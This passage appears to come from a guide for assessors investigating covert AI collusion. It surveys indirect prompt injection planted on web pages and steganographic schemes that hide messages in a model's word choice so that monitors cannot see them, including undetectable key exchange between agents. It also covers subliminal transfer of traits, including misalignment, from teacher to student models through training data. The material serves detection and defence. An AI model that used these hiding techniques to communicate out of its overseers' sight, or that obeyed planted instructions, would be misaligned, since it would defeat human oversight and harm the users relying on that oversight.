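Hidden text meant for machines can also be written in ordinary language. Indirect prompt injection means planting instructions in material that an AI system will read while working for someone else. AI Productivity's *Palo Alto Networks Finds Prompt Injection Attacks Actively Weaponized Across the Web* reports that in December 2025, researchers at the security company found a web page that used 24 such techniques at once to get past AI systems that screen advertisements. In July 2025, the newspaper Nikkei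 reported that 17 research papers posted online, from 14 institutions, contained hidden instructions telling AI reviewers to judge them favourably.

Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026), published in April, searched for prompt injections in Common Crawl, a public archive that adds two to three billion web pages each month. Software looked for familiar phrases, Google's Gemini model classified the purpose of each suspicious passage, and people then reviewed the results. Most of the initial matches were harmless articles about prompt injection. The real cases included pranks, guidance for AI summaries, attempts to promote a business and requests that AI systems stay away. A few were attempts to steal data or delete files, and most of these were unsophisticated. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gave no totals, so the increase may be from a low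 base. The archive also leaves out most social media.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) reports a search of 1.2 billion addresses from the October 2025 archive, which confirmed 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in a million. Two other search services brought the total to 15,387 instructions, 95% of which came from 54 templates. The search relied on a list of 3,963 phrases, so it would have missed instructions in unfamiliar wording and anything in code.

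About 70% of the instructions were in parts of a page that browsers never display, such as comments and the technical headers sent with it. Others were in the displayed part but were hard or impossible to see because the text was tiny, matched the background or lay behind something else. Most were meant to disrupt automated readers, protect content from reuse or expose bots, and only 13 were meant to extract secrets. In 5,200 trials with 13 models, the highest compliance rate was 8%, among smaller models that received the page as plain text. The rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the models' input included the page's structure.

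Unlike a code between two agents, these instructions are in plain language and don't have to be agreed in advance. Any capable model that receives the raw page can read them, so a monitor model can read them as well as the target can. Only a person looking at the screen, or a monitor that receives just the displayed text, will miss them. The behavior they cause can still look like collusion. McKerchar warns in *Inside the lethal trifecta* that one agent can pass a planted instruction to others through its messages or a shared memory. If several agents suddenly do the same odd thing, the assessor should check whether they all read the same page before concluding that they made a plan.

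### The first checks

The assessor should save the raw bytes of every message before any software cleans them up, since cleaning destroys the evidence, and then list every character that the task does not call for. Some will be innocent, because emoji and several writing systems, including Persian, use invisible joining characters. Unicode normalisation, a standard procedure that replaces many variant characters with a common form, helps, but it leaves some invisible characters and look-alike letters in place, so the assessor has to find those separately.

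If a message contains unexpected characters, the assessor can remove them, or replace them with the ones from a message about a different secret, and check whether the receiver's guess changes.

For web pages and documents, the assessor compares what a person sees with what the agent received. Khodayari and colleagues loaded each page in a browser, waited 30 seconds for it to finish changing, and then measured the size, contrast and position of the suspicious text. Headers, comments and metadata never appear on the screen, so the assessor has to search them separately.

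Watermark detectors are harder to obtain. Anthropic offers its detector to eligible groups, such as regulators and independent researchers, and to some businesses, while OpenAI approves applicants case by case. A positive result means that the provider's model probably processed the text, perhaps only to translate it. The result is most useful when it contradicts the log, for instance when a message logged as coming from a person carries Claude's mark. A single positive is weak evidence, however, because a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate would flag about 100 of every 10,000 unmarked messages.

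A watermark detector can miss a mark if the message is too short, consists mostly of code, or has been reworded, or if the mark depends on a key that the assessor does not have. The character checks cannot detect a payload that lies in the choice between ordinary words. The parity code, which signals with odd and even word counts, would pass all of these checks.

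## Hiding a message in a model's choice of words

Generative steganography uses the bits of a hidden message, instead of the usual random number, to pick each token. A receiver that can reconstruct the choices can read the bits back. In the schemes that researchers have analysed most closely, the sampling software hides the message and has full access to the token probabilities, so these schemes don't show whether a model can do anything similar unaided.

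### Letting the payload pick the word

Suppose a model has written "The meeting went" and four words could come next. The sender and receiver give each one a code word:

| Next word | Probability | Code word |
|---|---|---|
| well | 1/2 | 0 |
| smoothly | 1/4 | 10 |
| badly | 1/8 | 110 |
| quickly | 1/8 | 111 |

The software reads payload bits until they match a code word, then writes the word assigned to that code word. If the payload starts with 110, the software writes "badly". No code word is the beginning of another, so the receiver always knows where each one ends.

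If the payload is random, its first bit is 0 half the time, so "well" appears half the time. The first two bits are 10 a quarter of the time, which gives "smoothly" its quarter, and the remaining two words get an eighth each. The text follows the model's distribution exactly, so the scheme is perfectly secure in Cachin's sense. The average number of bits per word is

½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 3 + ⅛ × 3 = 1.75

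This is also the entropy of the distribution. No perfectly secure scheme can average more, because a choice with 1.75 bits of unpredictability cannot convey more than 1.75 bits.

As with the parity code, the payload must look random for this to work, so a careful sender encrypts it first. This way of assigning code words is called Huffman coding. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (Yan, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes its use in early schemes based on neural networks.

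### The cost of a small mismatch

The four-word example comes out exactly because every probability is a power of one half. Real probabilities rarely are. Suppose the model gives "begin" a probability of 0.6 and "start" 0.4. If "begin" stands for 0 and "start" for 1, a random payload makes each appear half the time. The relative entropy is

0.6 log₂(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 log₂(0.4/0.5) ≈ 0.029 bits per token

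One such choice gives a monitor almost no evidence, but 1,000 of them give about 29 bits, or odds of more than 500 million to one. A simple count would also expose the code, because "begin" would appear about 600 times in ordinary text and about 500 times in coded text, while either count typically varies by about 16 by chance. Real text does not repeat one choice a thousand times, but a monitor with access to the model's probabilities can add up evidence from different choices in the same way.

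The 0.029 bits are the amount by which the sender exceeds the limit, because the choice between "begin" and "start" has an entropy of 0.971 bits and the code uses it to send one full bit.

### Arithmetic coding

Ziegler, Deng and Rush applied arithmetic coding to language models in 2019. This method spreads the payload bits over several words, so the probabilities no longer have to be powers of one half. The software treats the whole payload as a binary fraction between 0 and 1. It divides the line from 0 to 1 into one segment for each possible word, with each segment's length equal to the word's probability. It writes the word whose segment contains the fraction, then divides that segment in the same way to choose the next word.

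Suppose a payload starts with 10110011, or about 0.70 as a binary fraction, and every choice is between a word with probability 0.6 and one with probability 0.4.

1. The first split is at 0.6. The fraction lies above it, so the software writes the less likely word and keeps the segment from 0.6 to 1.
2. The next split is at 0.84. The software writes the likelier word and keeps 0.6 to 0.84.
3. The next split is at 0.744. The software again writes the likelier word and keeps 0.6 to 0.744.
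4. The next split is at 0.6864. The software writes the less likely word and keeps 0.6864 to 0.744.

The receiver repeats the divisions and gets the same segment. Every fraction between 0.6864 and 0.744 starts with the binary digits 101, so the four words convey three bits. Over a long text, the rate approaches the entropy, about 0.97 bits for each of these choices.

With a random payload and unlimited numerical precision, the text would follow the model's distribution exactly. But computers round the boundaries between segments, which leaves a small relative entropy at each token. If it were 0.0001 bits, a monitor would need 10,000 tokens to collect one bit of evidence. So the guarantee is approximate and weakens as the text gets longer.

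### Couplings

Schroeder de Witt, Sokota and colleagues removed this remaining error in 2023, in *Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling*. A coupling is a table of joint probabilities for two random quantities that leaves the probabilities of each one unchanged. As Yan and colleagues summarise the central result, a scheme is perfectly secure if and only if some coupling of payload and text produces it. For one payload bit and the choice between "begin" and "start", the best coupling is:

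| | begin | start | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payload bit 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Payload bit 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Total | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 |

To send a 0, the sender always writes "begin". To send a 1, it writes "start" four times out of five and "begin" the rest of the time. The totals in the bottom row match the model's word probabilities exactly, so an observer can't tell from the text that it carries a message. A receiver who sees "start" knows the bit was 1, but after "begin" there is still a one-in-six chance that it was 1. The word conveys 0.61 bits on average. Any other table with the same totals conveys at most as much, and the tables that convey the most are those with the lowest joint entropy, which gives the method its name.

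Longer payload blocks waste less capacity. A 16-bit block has 65,536 possible values. The sender can assign 60% of them to "begin" and 40% to "start", splitting only one value between the two words, so the word conveys nearly the full 0.97 bits. Each further word narrows down the remaining values, but less efficiently once only a few are left. Each bit added to the block doubles the computation per token, which limits the block's size. The receiver may also settle on a wrong value, though the sender can make this rare by writing more words.

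Later schemes need less computation. A scheme that Yan and Murawaki published in 2026 also leaves the distribution unchanged, and it used close to 100% of the available entropy in tests.

*Secret Collusion*, an online essay by researchers who worked on the coupling result, concludes that agents can "under certain conditions" exchange secrets that no passive eavesdropper can detect. These conditions are hard to meet, because the payload must look random and the sender and receiver must compute exactly the same next-token probabilities.

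### Sampling with a secret key

In 2023, Christ, Gunn and Zamir introduced a watermarking scheme that relaxes the last condition, because its receiver needs neither the model nor the prompt. *Undetectable Steganography for Language Models* (Zamir, 2024) extended the scheme to carry any message.

The scheme treats each token as a short string of binary digits, which the model produces one at a time. Suppose the next digit should be 1 with probability p. Ordinary software draws a random number between 0 and 1 and writes a 1 if the number is no greater than p. The keyed software follows the same rule but computes the number with a pseudorandom function, a formula whose outputs look random to anyone without the key. The digit is still 1 with probability p, so the text has the same distribution as text from ordinary software.

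Someone with the key can recompute k for each digit and score it: −ln k if the digit is 1, and −ln(1 − k) if it is 0. Text unrelated to the key averages a score of 1 per digit. Text written with the key averages

1 + ln 2 × H

where H is the digit's entropy in bits. For a digit with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, this is about 1.67. For a digit that could not have been otherwise, it is 1, and the key leaves no trace.

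Zamir's scheme sends the payload one bit at a time, feeding each bit into the pseudorandom function along with the key. The receiver keeps two running scores, one assuming the bit is 0 and one assuming it is 1, and accepts the bit whose score first passes a threshold. The sender can compute the same scores, so both sides know when to move on to the next bit. With a simple multi-bit watermark that uses a different key for each possible payload, the receiver would have to try over a million keys to read 20 bits.

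Zamir proves that the payload can grow in proportion to the length of the text, which is the best possible up to a constant factor. That factor matters in practice because chance variation in the score has a standard deviation of 1 per digit. At probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the right score therefore needs about 36 digits to rise four standard deviations above the level expected by chance. In the paper's example, the open-weight model Llama 2 hides two initials, or 10 bits, in about 155 words of an email to a professor.

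Without the key, no efficient test can distinguish this text from the model's ordinary output, even if the tester can submit many prompts and choose each one based on earlier answers. This is stronger than SynthID-Text's usual guarantee. To achieve this, the software uses true randomness to write the opening of each response until the opening is unpredictable enough, then adds the opening to the pseudorandom function's input, so the same prompt does not keep producing the same text. If the opening needs 128 bits of entropy and the text has 2 bits per token, the first 64 tokens carry no payload, so a one-line reply carries none.

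The proof also assumes that pseudorandom functions exist, which is equivalent to the assumption Hopper and colleagues needed. It further assumes that the unpredictability is spread through the text, so that a long stretch of r tokens contains at least roughly √r bits of entropy. Ordinary prose easily meets this condition because its entropy grows in proportion to its length.

Zamir's scheme works poorly when the text is edited. *Ideal Pseudorandom Codes* (2024) studies error-correcting codes that could help. Their output looks random to anyone without the key, but the receiver can still recover the payload when a constant fraction of the symbols is wrong.

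Zamir also points out that a model running offline could use its answers to leak internal information to whoever reads them later. This is Lampson's confinement problem, except that the information is hidden in the wording of the answer instead of the cents on the bill.

### Starting without a shared key

Two agents that work for different companies may never have had a chance to agree on a secret key. Cryptographers normally solve this problem with key exchange, in which two parties send each other public messages that let both of them, but not a listener, compute the same secret. The messages can be made to look like random digits, so agents could in principle hide them in their wording. This is difficult because each agent has private instructions and memories, and the other agent cannot recompute its token probabilities without them.

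The agents could instead use a public rule that needs no such knowledge, such as the parity code. But suppose 60% of an agent's natural replies have an even number of words. To stay undetectable, the agent has to keep that proportion, and by the same reasoning as in the coupling table, it can then send a random bit correctly at most 90% of the time. Ordinary key exchange fails if even one bit is wrong. Adding a standard error-correcting code would not help, because a monitor could check for the code's regularities too.

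Vaikuntanathan and Zamir's *Undetectable Conversations Between AI Agents via Pseudorandom Noise-Resilient Key Exchange* was accepted at FOCS, a leading conference in theoretical computer science (FOCS, *Accepted Papers*, 2026). They construct a form of key exchange that tolerates a constant rate of errors while its messages still look random. Under cryptographic assumptions, they prove that two agents with no shared secret can establish a key and then hold a hidden conversation. They also prove that no efficient observer who only reads the exchange can tell it from an honest one, even one who knows both models, their private contexts and the protocol. Enough of the agents' messages must be at least slightly unpredictable, but each can be short.

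Given this result, the agents don't need a shared secret, but both must still run the same protocol precisely. An assessor who cannot find a key can therefore still ask where the protocol would have come from and whether either agent has software that could execute it.

### One text inside another of the same length

A much simpler method has higher capacity but no provable security. *LLMs can hide text in other text of the same length* (Norelli and Bronstein, 2025) describes how to hide one readable text inside another with the same number of tokens. An open model with 8 billion parameters can encode or decode a paragraph on a laptop in seconds.

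The method converts the text to be hidden into a list of ranks. At each step a model can sort its vocabulary from most to least probable, and a token's rank is its place in that order. In the paper's example, the opening words of a complaint about the Roman government have ranks 1, 69, 77, 1, 40 and 3. The software then gives the model a secret prompt, such as a request for a roast boar recipe, and makes it write the token with rank 1, then the token with rank 69, and so on. A receiver with the same model and the secret prompt reads the ranks off the recipe and uses them to rebuild the complaint.

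This works because good models predict ordinary prose well. The words of an ordinary message mostly have low ranks, so the cover text consists mostly of words that are likely under the model. The method therefore needs a predictable message, unlike the coding schemes, which require random-looking bits. When Norelli and Bronstein hid a string of random characters in a cover text meant to be a recipe, the result was gibberish.

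To measure plausibility, the researchers had the model Llama 3 8B calculate the probability of 1,000 real Reddit posts, each cut to 85 tokens. They then hid each of three of these posts in 100 different cover texts. The probabilities of the cover texts fell within the range of the real posts, while those of random English words did not. But on average, the cover texts were less probable than the posts they concealed. The same difference appeared with another model, Phi-3.

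The reason is that a rank does not reflect how certain the model is. After "Britain was invaded twice by Gaius Julius", Llama 3 8B gives "Caesar" a probability above 95%. The method writes "Caesar" only if the corresponding token in the hidden text has a rank of 1. In a magazine article that Norelli and Bronstein analysed, only about 40% of tokens had that rank.

The difference is large by Cachin's measure. If ordinary text contains the expected word 95% of the time and the cover text only 40% of the time, the relative entropy for that one token is at least 1 bit, about as much as for 35 choices between "begin" and "start". Text can stay on topic and read smoothly while missing too many of the words a model would almost always have written. Norelli and Bronstein do not claim formal security, which they call ill-suited to a setting where nobody can say exactly how plausible a text is.

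Some cover texts were about as probable as their originals, so comparing probabilities does not identify every cover text. An assessor who decodes a suspicious message with the wrong prompt can also get another readable text, and a sender under pressure could offer such a prompt as the key. A readable result is therefore weak evidence of what the sender meant, unless the receiver's behaviour also depends on that result.

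Norelli and Bronstein warn that a company could use the method to deliver an unfiltered model's answers hidden inside a safe model's compliant ones. The visible text would pass any review of its content.

### What gets in the way

The first obstacle is that predictable text can hide little information. Sending a 128-bit key takes about 73 tokens at 1.75 bits per token, but about 1,600 when the model is 99% sure of each token. Agents that exchange code, forms or short confirmations therefore have little room to hide a message. Short messages are less limited than long ones, since 2 bits are enough to point to one of four options. Yan and colleagues add that text can generally hide less data than images or audio, because changing one token affects the meaning far more than changing one pixel.

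Most generative schemes also require the sender and receiver to run the same model and see its token probabilities, which companies that sell access to a model often withhold. A few newer schemes need only the model's text output, or let the receiver read the message without the model.

Conventional schemes need the sender and receiver to share the same preceding text as well as the same model. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ACF*, point out that agents update their memories as they work, so the two contexts may no longer match. Even a small difference can break the synchronisation these schemes depend on. The two sides could send each other their current prompts, but they would also have to protect this second channel, and an assessor could look for it.

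Tokenisation is another source of errors. The sender's model produces tokens, but the receiver gets text and has to divide it into tokens again. If the sender wrote "un" and "likely" as two tokens and the receiver's software reads "unlikely" as one, the receiver reconstructs the wrong choice and may misread everything that follows. Yan and colleagues compare six remedies. Three guarantee correct extraction but change the model's distribution, and two preserve the distribution but allow occasional errors. The sixth, SyncPool, does both, but its capacity falls to zero when it has to cover the model's whole vocabulary.

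Finally, the two sides may calculate different probabilities even for identical input. Computers round intermediate results, and the rounding can depend on the processor and the order of operations. Hosted models can therefore give slightly different next-token distributions for the same prompt. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can reverse their ranks. In the equal-length method, this gives the receiver one wrong word, and since the model uses that word to predict the next, the rest of the hidden text can turn into nonsense.

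These failures mostly damage the receiver's copy of the hidden message and leave the cover text looking normal. One visible sign is that, in current experiments, generation often stops as soon as the payload runs out, sometimes mid-sentence. An assessor can search for such endings, although length limits and software faults also cause them. Paraphrasing a message before it reaches the receiver also disrupts these schemes.

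### How researchers test the schemes

An assessor who reads that a scheme is "undetectable" needs to know what the researchers compared it with. The August 2026 survey by Yan and colleagues covers 148 ways of hiding messages in text and 60 ways of detecting them. It also records how researchers evaluated their work in 95 papers on generative schemes, 36 of them from 2025 or later. The survey collects published results and does not rerun the experiments.

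Many of these papers use perplexity to measure text quality and treat lower values as better. But a scheme that chooses the most likely words too often produces text with lower perplexity than ordinary output, and a monitor can detect the difference. Yan and colleagues describe this as a conflict between making text seem natural to a reader and matching the statistics of ordinary text. Perplexity therefore indicates how well a message is hidden only when researchers compare it with the perplexity of ordinary text produced under the same conditions.

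Relative entropy is closer to Cachin's definition, but papers calculate it in different ways. Some compare the model's distribution with the altered one at every token. Others convert whole texts into lists of numbers, assume the numbers follow bell curves, and compare the curves' averages and spreads. The second method gives zero whenever the averages and spreads match, even if the two sets of texts differ in other ways, so a low result is much weaker evidence.

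Researchers also train classifiers to separate cover texts from ordinary ones. The five detectors they use most often date from 2019 and 2020, before the current generation of language models. Of the 60 detection methods in the survey, only five are suited to large language models. Researchers tested 43 of the methods on film reviews, 46 on tweets and 31 on news articles. If a detector of this kind does no better than guessing, it may be too weak, so its score is little evidence about messages between agents.

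Most of the 95 papers use neither human judges nor a language model as a judge. This omission matters even for schemes with a proof of perfect security, because the proof compares the cover text only with a particular model's output for a particular prompt. A message can match that output exactly and still look wrong to someone who knows the task, for example because it answers a question nobody asked. The proof suits messages between agents better than a person's letters, because a monitor expects agents to send model output. But it covers only the text, so an assessor can still test whether the receiver behaves as if it has learned the secret.

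## Traits passed from model to model through training data

A model trained on another model's text can pick up the other's habits even when the text never mentions them. This effect, called subliminal learning, does not require the model to decode anything, unlike a message hidden in word choice. It matters for distillation, the common practice of training one model (the student) to imitate the output of another (the teacher).

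Cloud, Le and colleagues described the effect in a 2025 preprint, which *Nature* published in 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. In their best-known experiment, a preference for owls passed from a teacher model to a student model through lists of numbers.

### The owl experiment

1. The researchers give the teacher a trait, usually through a system prompt, which is a standing instruction placed before every conversation. Here it says that the model loves owls.
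2. They ask the teacher to continue thousands of short number sequences.
3. Software discards every answer that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
4. The researchers fine-tune the student on the remaining answers, meaning that they train an already finished model a little further. The student starts as a copy of the same model as the teacher but never sees the system prompt.
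5. They ask the student, in many different phrasings, to name its favourite animal.

Particle.news' *Nature Study Finds ‘Subliminal Learning’ Lets LLMs Inherit Hidden Traits* reports that owls appeared in over 60% of answers, against a baseline of about 12%. However, Zur, Loftus and colleagues report in *It's Owl in the Numbers* that preferences for only seven of 18 animals transferred in the original tests on an open-weight model.

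Cloud and colleagues also used misaligned teachers, which gave malicious answers to ordinary questions. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911, but students trained on the remaining numbers were still more likely to give unethical and dangerous answers, as Scientific American reports. One such answer, "The best solution is to murder him in his sleep", became the title of a news report by Hughes.

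Several controls narrow down the cause. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, note that the original team could not identify the trait from the numbers by asking another language model to judge them or by showing them to a model as examples in its context window. Shuffling the numbers across answers, which kept every number but changed their order, sharply reduced transfer in GPT-4.1 nano. Transfer also failed between most models that had started from different weights. According to Nature Asia, the researchers caution that favourite animals and trees are simple traits and that more complex ones need further study.

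### Why the starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem about a student model that starts with the same weights as its teacher. The teacher acquires a trait through a small change to those weights, and the student then takes one small training step to imitate the teacher's output. The theorem shows that this step cannot move the student further from the teacher, whatever the output is about. The step either moves the student's weights partly in the direction the teacher moved, which brings some of the trait with it, or does not move them in that direction at all.

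A model with two weights shows why. Suppose its numerical output rises by 1 when the first weight rises by 1, and by 2 when the second does. Training the teacher to love owls changes its weights by (3, 1), in some very small unit, so its output rises by 3 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 5. The student's output is now 5 below the teacher's, and training adjusts each of the student's weights in proportion to that weight's effect on the output, which gives a step of 5 × (1, 2) = (5, 10). Multiplying the matching entries of the two weight changes and adding the results gives 5 × 3 + 10 × 1 = 25. This is positive, so the student's weights have moved partly in the direction that made the teacher love owls, even though the student trained only on numbers.

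*Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (Madl, 2026) gives a general formula for the student's step. The step is proportional to JᵀJΔ, where Δ is the teacher's change in weights and J records how strongly each output responds to each weight. The dot product of this step with Δ is proportional to ‖JΔ‖², a sum of squares, which is never negative, so the step never points against the teacher's change.

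This guarantee does not hold for a student with different starting weights. If the student's output began 8 above the teacher's original output, the gap would be −3 and the step would be (−3, −6). The comparison would then give −15, so imitation would push the student away from the trait.

The theorem covers only one training step, and it gives the direction of the student's change but not its size. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tested longer training on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The network had ten outputs for the digits and three with no meaning. The student learned only to match the teacher's three meaningless outputs on images of random noise, yet it recognised 55% of real digits on average, compared with 10% for guessing.

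The training steps pointed slightly towards the trait 78% of the time. When the researchers removed the part of each step that pointed towards the trait, accuracy fell to 10%, but the student matched the meaningless outputs just as well as before. This is good evidence that the theorem's mechanism works over many steps in a small network, but it does not show that the mechanism fully explains how traits pass between large language models.

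### What the numbers carry

Zur and colleagues proposed that certain tokens are entangled, meaning that raising the probability of one also raises the other's. A model has tens of thousands of tokens but only a few thousand internal numbers to represent them, so the representations of unrelated tokens have to overlap. On this account, a teacher model that favors owls writes "087" slightly more often, and a student model that learns to write "087" becomes slightly more likely to say "owl".

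Without any training, researchers told the open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B that it loved the number 23, and the share of answers naming the cat as its favourite animal rose from 1% to 90%. For most animals, the numbers entangled with an animal in this way appeared unusually often in data from the teacher that favoured that animal. Stopping the teacher from using improbable tokens reduced owl transfer in GPT-4.1 nano from 60% to about 28%, so rare tokens explain only part of the effect.

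Schrodi and colleagues then showed that entanglement is not necessary. Their student models still acquired the trait when trained only on tokens that were not entangled, according to *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026). The team traced the signal to divergence tokens, the few positions where teachers with different traits would write different numbers. At most positions, a teacher that loves owls and one that loves cats would write the same number, so those positions carry no information about the trait. Hiding the divergence tokens from the student during training eliminated the effect.

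The word "entangled" can also mean several things. *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (2026) distinguishes at least four kinds of link between an animal and a number, such as appearing together in a model's output or having similar internal representations, and notes that evidence for one does not establish the others. Its experiments do not determine what causes transfer through fine-tuning.

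The part of the training data that carries a trait seems to vary between models. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers that matched only how often the teacher began an answer with each number. The small Pythia models kept 40% to 92% of the transfer, while OLMo models kept 5% to 36%, which is closer to what Cloud and colleagues found when they shuffled the numbers.

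Removing a visible pattern from the data may therefore do little to stop the trait from being transferred. *The Balloon Effect* (2026) adjusted the data until a measurable difference in the numbers shrank from 4.66 percentage points to about zero. Transfer was then 104% of its earlier level, compared with 83% after a control adjustment to something unrelated. The gap between those two figures could be due to chance.

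### What changes inside the student

These experiments locate the signal in the data but do not explain how training on it produces a preference. Blank and colleagues trace the preference to a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers that shifts a model's behaviour when added to its activations. They calculated the vector by subtracting the teacher's average activations under a neutral system prompt from those under the trait prompt.

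Using this vector in place of the trait prompt still produced data that passed on the trait. Keeping the prompt but cancelling the vector prevented nearly all of the transfer. The students developed a similar vector, and undoing that change removed over half of the trait-related behaviour. The explanation also accounts for some cases where traits did not transfer. Steering had no effect on Qwen2.5-7B's preference for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs, and none of these preferences passed to students.

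Hadley and Gultepe got more mixed results in two other models. When they gave the teacher its trait by adding a steering vector, the student learned to imitate that vector closely, but when they used a system prompt, the student acquired the preference without any matching vector in its activations. The disagreement may be partly due to measurement, because Hadley and Gultepe got their reference vector by asking the model to talk about an animal, while Blank and colleagues used the trait prompt itself. But Hadley and Gultepe also failed to learn a working vector directly from the prompted teacher's data, so a single steering vector probably does not explain every case.

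They also added random noise to a model's weights and used the same noisy copy as both teacher and student. Transfer became 1.9 times stronger in Gemma and 1.3 times stronger in Llama. If the numbers carried meaningful associations, such as cats having nine lives, the noise should have weakened transfer. The result suggests that the signal depends at least partly on accidental quirks that teacher and student share.

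### The dispute over LoRA

Many of these experiments fine-tuned the student with LoRA, an efficient method that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. For a matrix of 4,000 by 4,000 weights, full fine-tuning can change 16 million numbers. LoRA instead adds the product of two thin matrices, whose width is called the rank. At rank 8, it trains only 64,000 numbers.

In June 2026, Nief, Fu and colleagues argued in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect depends on LoRA. They trained students on 10,000 examples at many ranks. Transfer was strongest at middle ranks, such as 8 for cats and 64 for owls, weaker at lower and higher ranks, and absent under full fine-tuning.

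Feng replied in July with *Subliminal learning happens at every rank* (2026). The earlier team had trained every rank with the same learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, but low ranks need larger steps. When Feng tuned the rate for each rank, the weakness at low ranks disappeared. High ranks and full fine-tuning needed more data, and full fine-tuning approached the others as the number of examples grew towards a million. Repeating examples was not enough, since training on the same 10,000 up to 40 times never matched two passes through 25,800 different examples.

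The difference at ordinary data sizes is still large. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) report that after training on 25,800 examples from a cat-loving teacher, a rank-1 student named the cat 87% of the time and a fully fine-tuned student did so 3% of the time. They also got a rank-256 student to acquire the trait by penalising large changes to its weights. They conclude that the cause is regularisation, a general term for limits on how freely training can change a model, rather than LoRA itself. Developers often use such limits to prevent side effects, but in these experiments the limits made the unintended transfer of the trait stronger.

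Tang and colleagues also obtained transfer in a small Pythia model using full fine-tuning and plain gradient descent, the simplest training algorithm. This result contradicts Blank and colleagues' claim that subliminal learning needs an algorithm that adapts its step size for each weight.

The claim that LoRA is necessary is therefore wrong, but another result from Nief and colleagues still holds because it does not depend on comparing ranks. They trained a Qwen student with its default system prompt in place. The student named the cat in 39% of its answers when they kept that prompt for the test, and in under 3% when they removed it.

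A failure to find transfer can also result more from the training settings than from the model. Nief and colleagues saw almost no transfer in Llama-3.1-8B. Hadley and Gultepe used 30,000 examples and tuned the training for each model, and their students of the same model chose the target animal almost every time.

### Teachers from other model families

Cloud and colleagues reported that transfer through numbers needed a shared base model. Tang and colleagues tested this by varying the starting weights, the order of the original training data, and the type of model. They counted how many students gave the target animal a higher probability than any control student, then measured how far those students exceeded their matched controls.

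| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia and OLMo, in either direction | 14% | 2.5 points |

Even the weakest of these effects was well beyond chance, so transfer can happen without a shared starting point, though it is far stronger with one. The strongest results between different Pythia models often required training the students for so long that their general language ability suffered, but in OLMo the training barely affected that ability.

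Transfer can also depend on which model is the teacher. In related experiments, the smallest Pythia model passed its preference to every larger one up to 2.8 billion parameters but acquired little from any of them. An assessor who tests only one direction could therefore miss transfer between two models.

Those experiments used a form of distillation in which the student writes the text and the teacher supplies its probabilities for each next token. The student learns from these probabilities, so it can acquire a trait from the teacher even though the teacher wrote none of the training text. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that misalignment can also pass to students this way.

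### Ordinary text as a carrier

*Covert Influence Between Language Models* (Shah et al., 2026) uses the term "covert influence" for the wider phenomenon, in which a student model acquires a teacher model's bias from data where a human reader or a language model judge would find little or no trace of it. Number sequences are only one example of such data.

In phantom transfer, introduced by Draganov and colleagues in 2026, a teacher that favors a subject such as the United Kingdom answers ordinary instructions. Software removes answers that mention the subject, and a judge model that has been given the subject checks for subtler signs. Students trained on the remaining answers still acquire the preference, even when they come from a different model family. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* reports the same result for positive sentiment toward Catholicism, New York City, Stalin and Ronald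 Reagan.

According to Feng and colleagues' summary, later work found that these answers do keep subtle traces of the preference, which human readers and judge models can often identify. These traces probably explain why the trait crosses model families, since different models learn similar associations from ordinary language. Readers can't see the trait in numbers, which transfer it only weakly between families. Careful reading therefore has some chance of catching the trait in the answers, which spread it most widely, while for numbers it matters more which models are related.

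A third method needs no new text at all. It starts from an existing collection of paired answers, one preferred and one rejected, and scores each pair by how much a trait prompt strengthens the teacher's preference:

w = [log π(r⁺ | p, s) − log π(r⁻ | p, s)] − [log π(r⁺ | p) − log π(r⁻ | p)]

Here π is the probability the teacher assigns to an answer, p the question, s the trait prompt, and r⁺ and r⁻ the preferred and rejected answers. If the preferred answer is twice as probable as the rejected one without the prompt and six times as probable with it, the score is log 6 − log 2, or about 1.1 using natural logarithms. Training on the highest-scoring pairs can pass on the trait, although the teacher wrote none of them. Feng and colleagues found that data selected by this score transferred the trait more strongly than the same number of examples chosen at random. They report that Shah and colleagues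 had seen the same with ordinary fine-tuning.

### Influence without a message

Subliminal learning does not require the teacher to intend anything. In some experiments, the system prompt included an instruction to imbue answers with love for the animal, which could count as telling the teacher to send a signal. But teachers that acquired the trait through fine-tuning or a steering vector also passed it on without any such instruction. The digit-recognition network, which cannot follow instructions, passed on its ability through meaningless outputs.

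Training changes the student's weights, and the preference appears later in its answers. The student never decodes a statement such as "the teacher loves owls", whereas agents that form a convention in conversation have to learn to read each other's signals. Tests of a suspected message, such as swapping it for another and watching the receiver's next decision, will not detect a change that happens only when a model trains on the data.

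Trait transfer between models is therefore not evidence of collusion. People could still exploit the effect deliberately. *Measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices* warns that someone with access to a company's fine-tuning service could use innocent-looking data to misalign a model.

### What to check in a training pipeline

The assessor should first record the exact base model and version behind each teacher and student. Teachers and students are commonly related, partly because related models often work better together. *Polyglot Teachers* (2026), a study of training data in many languages, recommends choosing both from the same family. If the records are missing, the student's writing may help identify its teacher. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) found that students reproduce grammatical patterns typical of their teachers.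 Using different base models for the teacher and student lowers the risk from number-like data but does not remove it.

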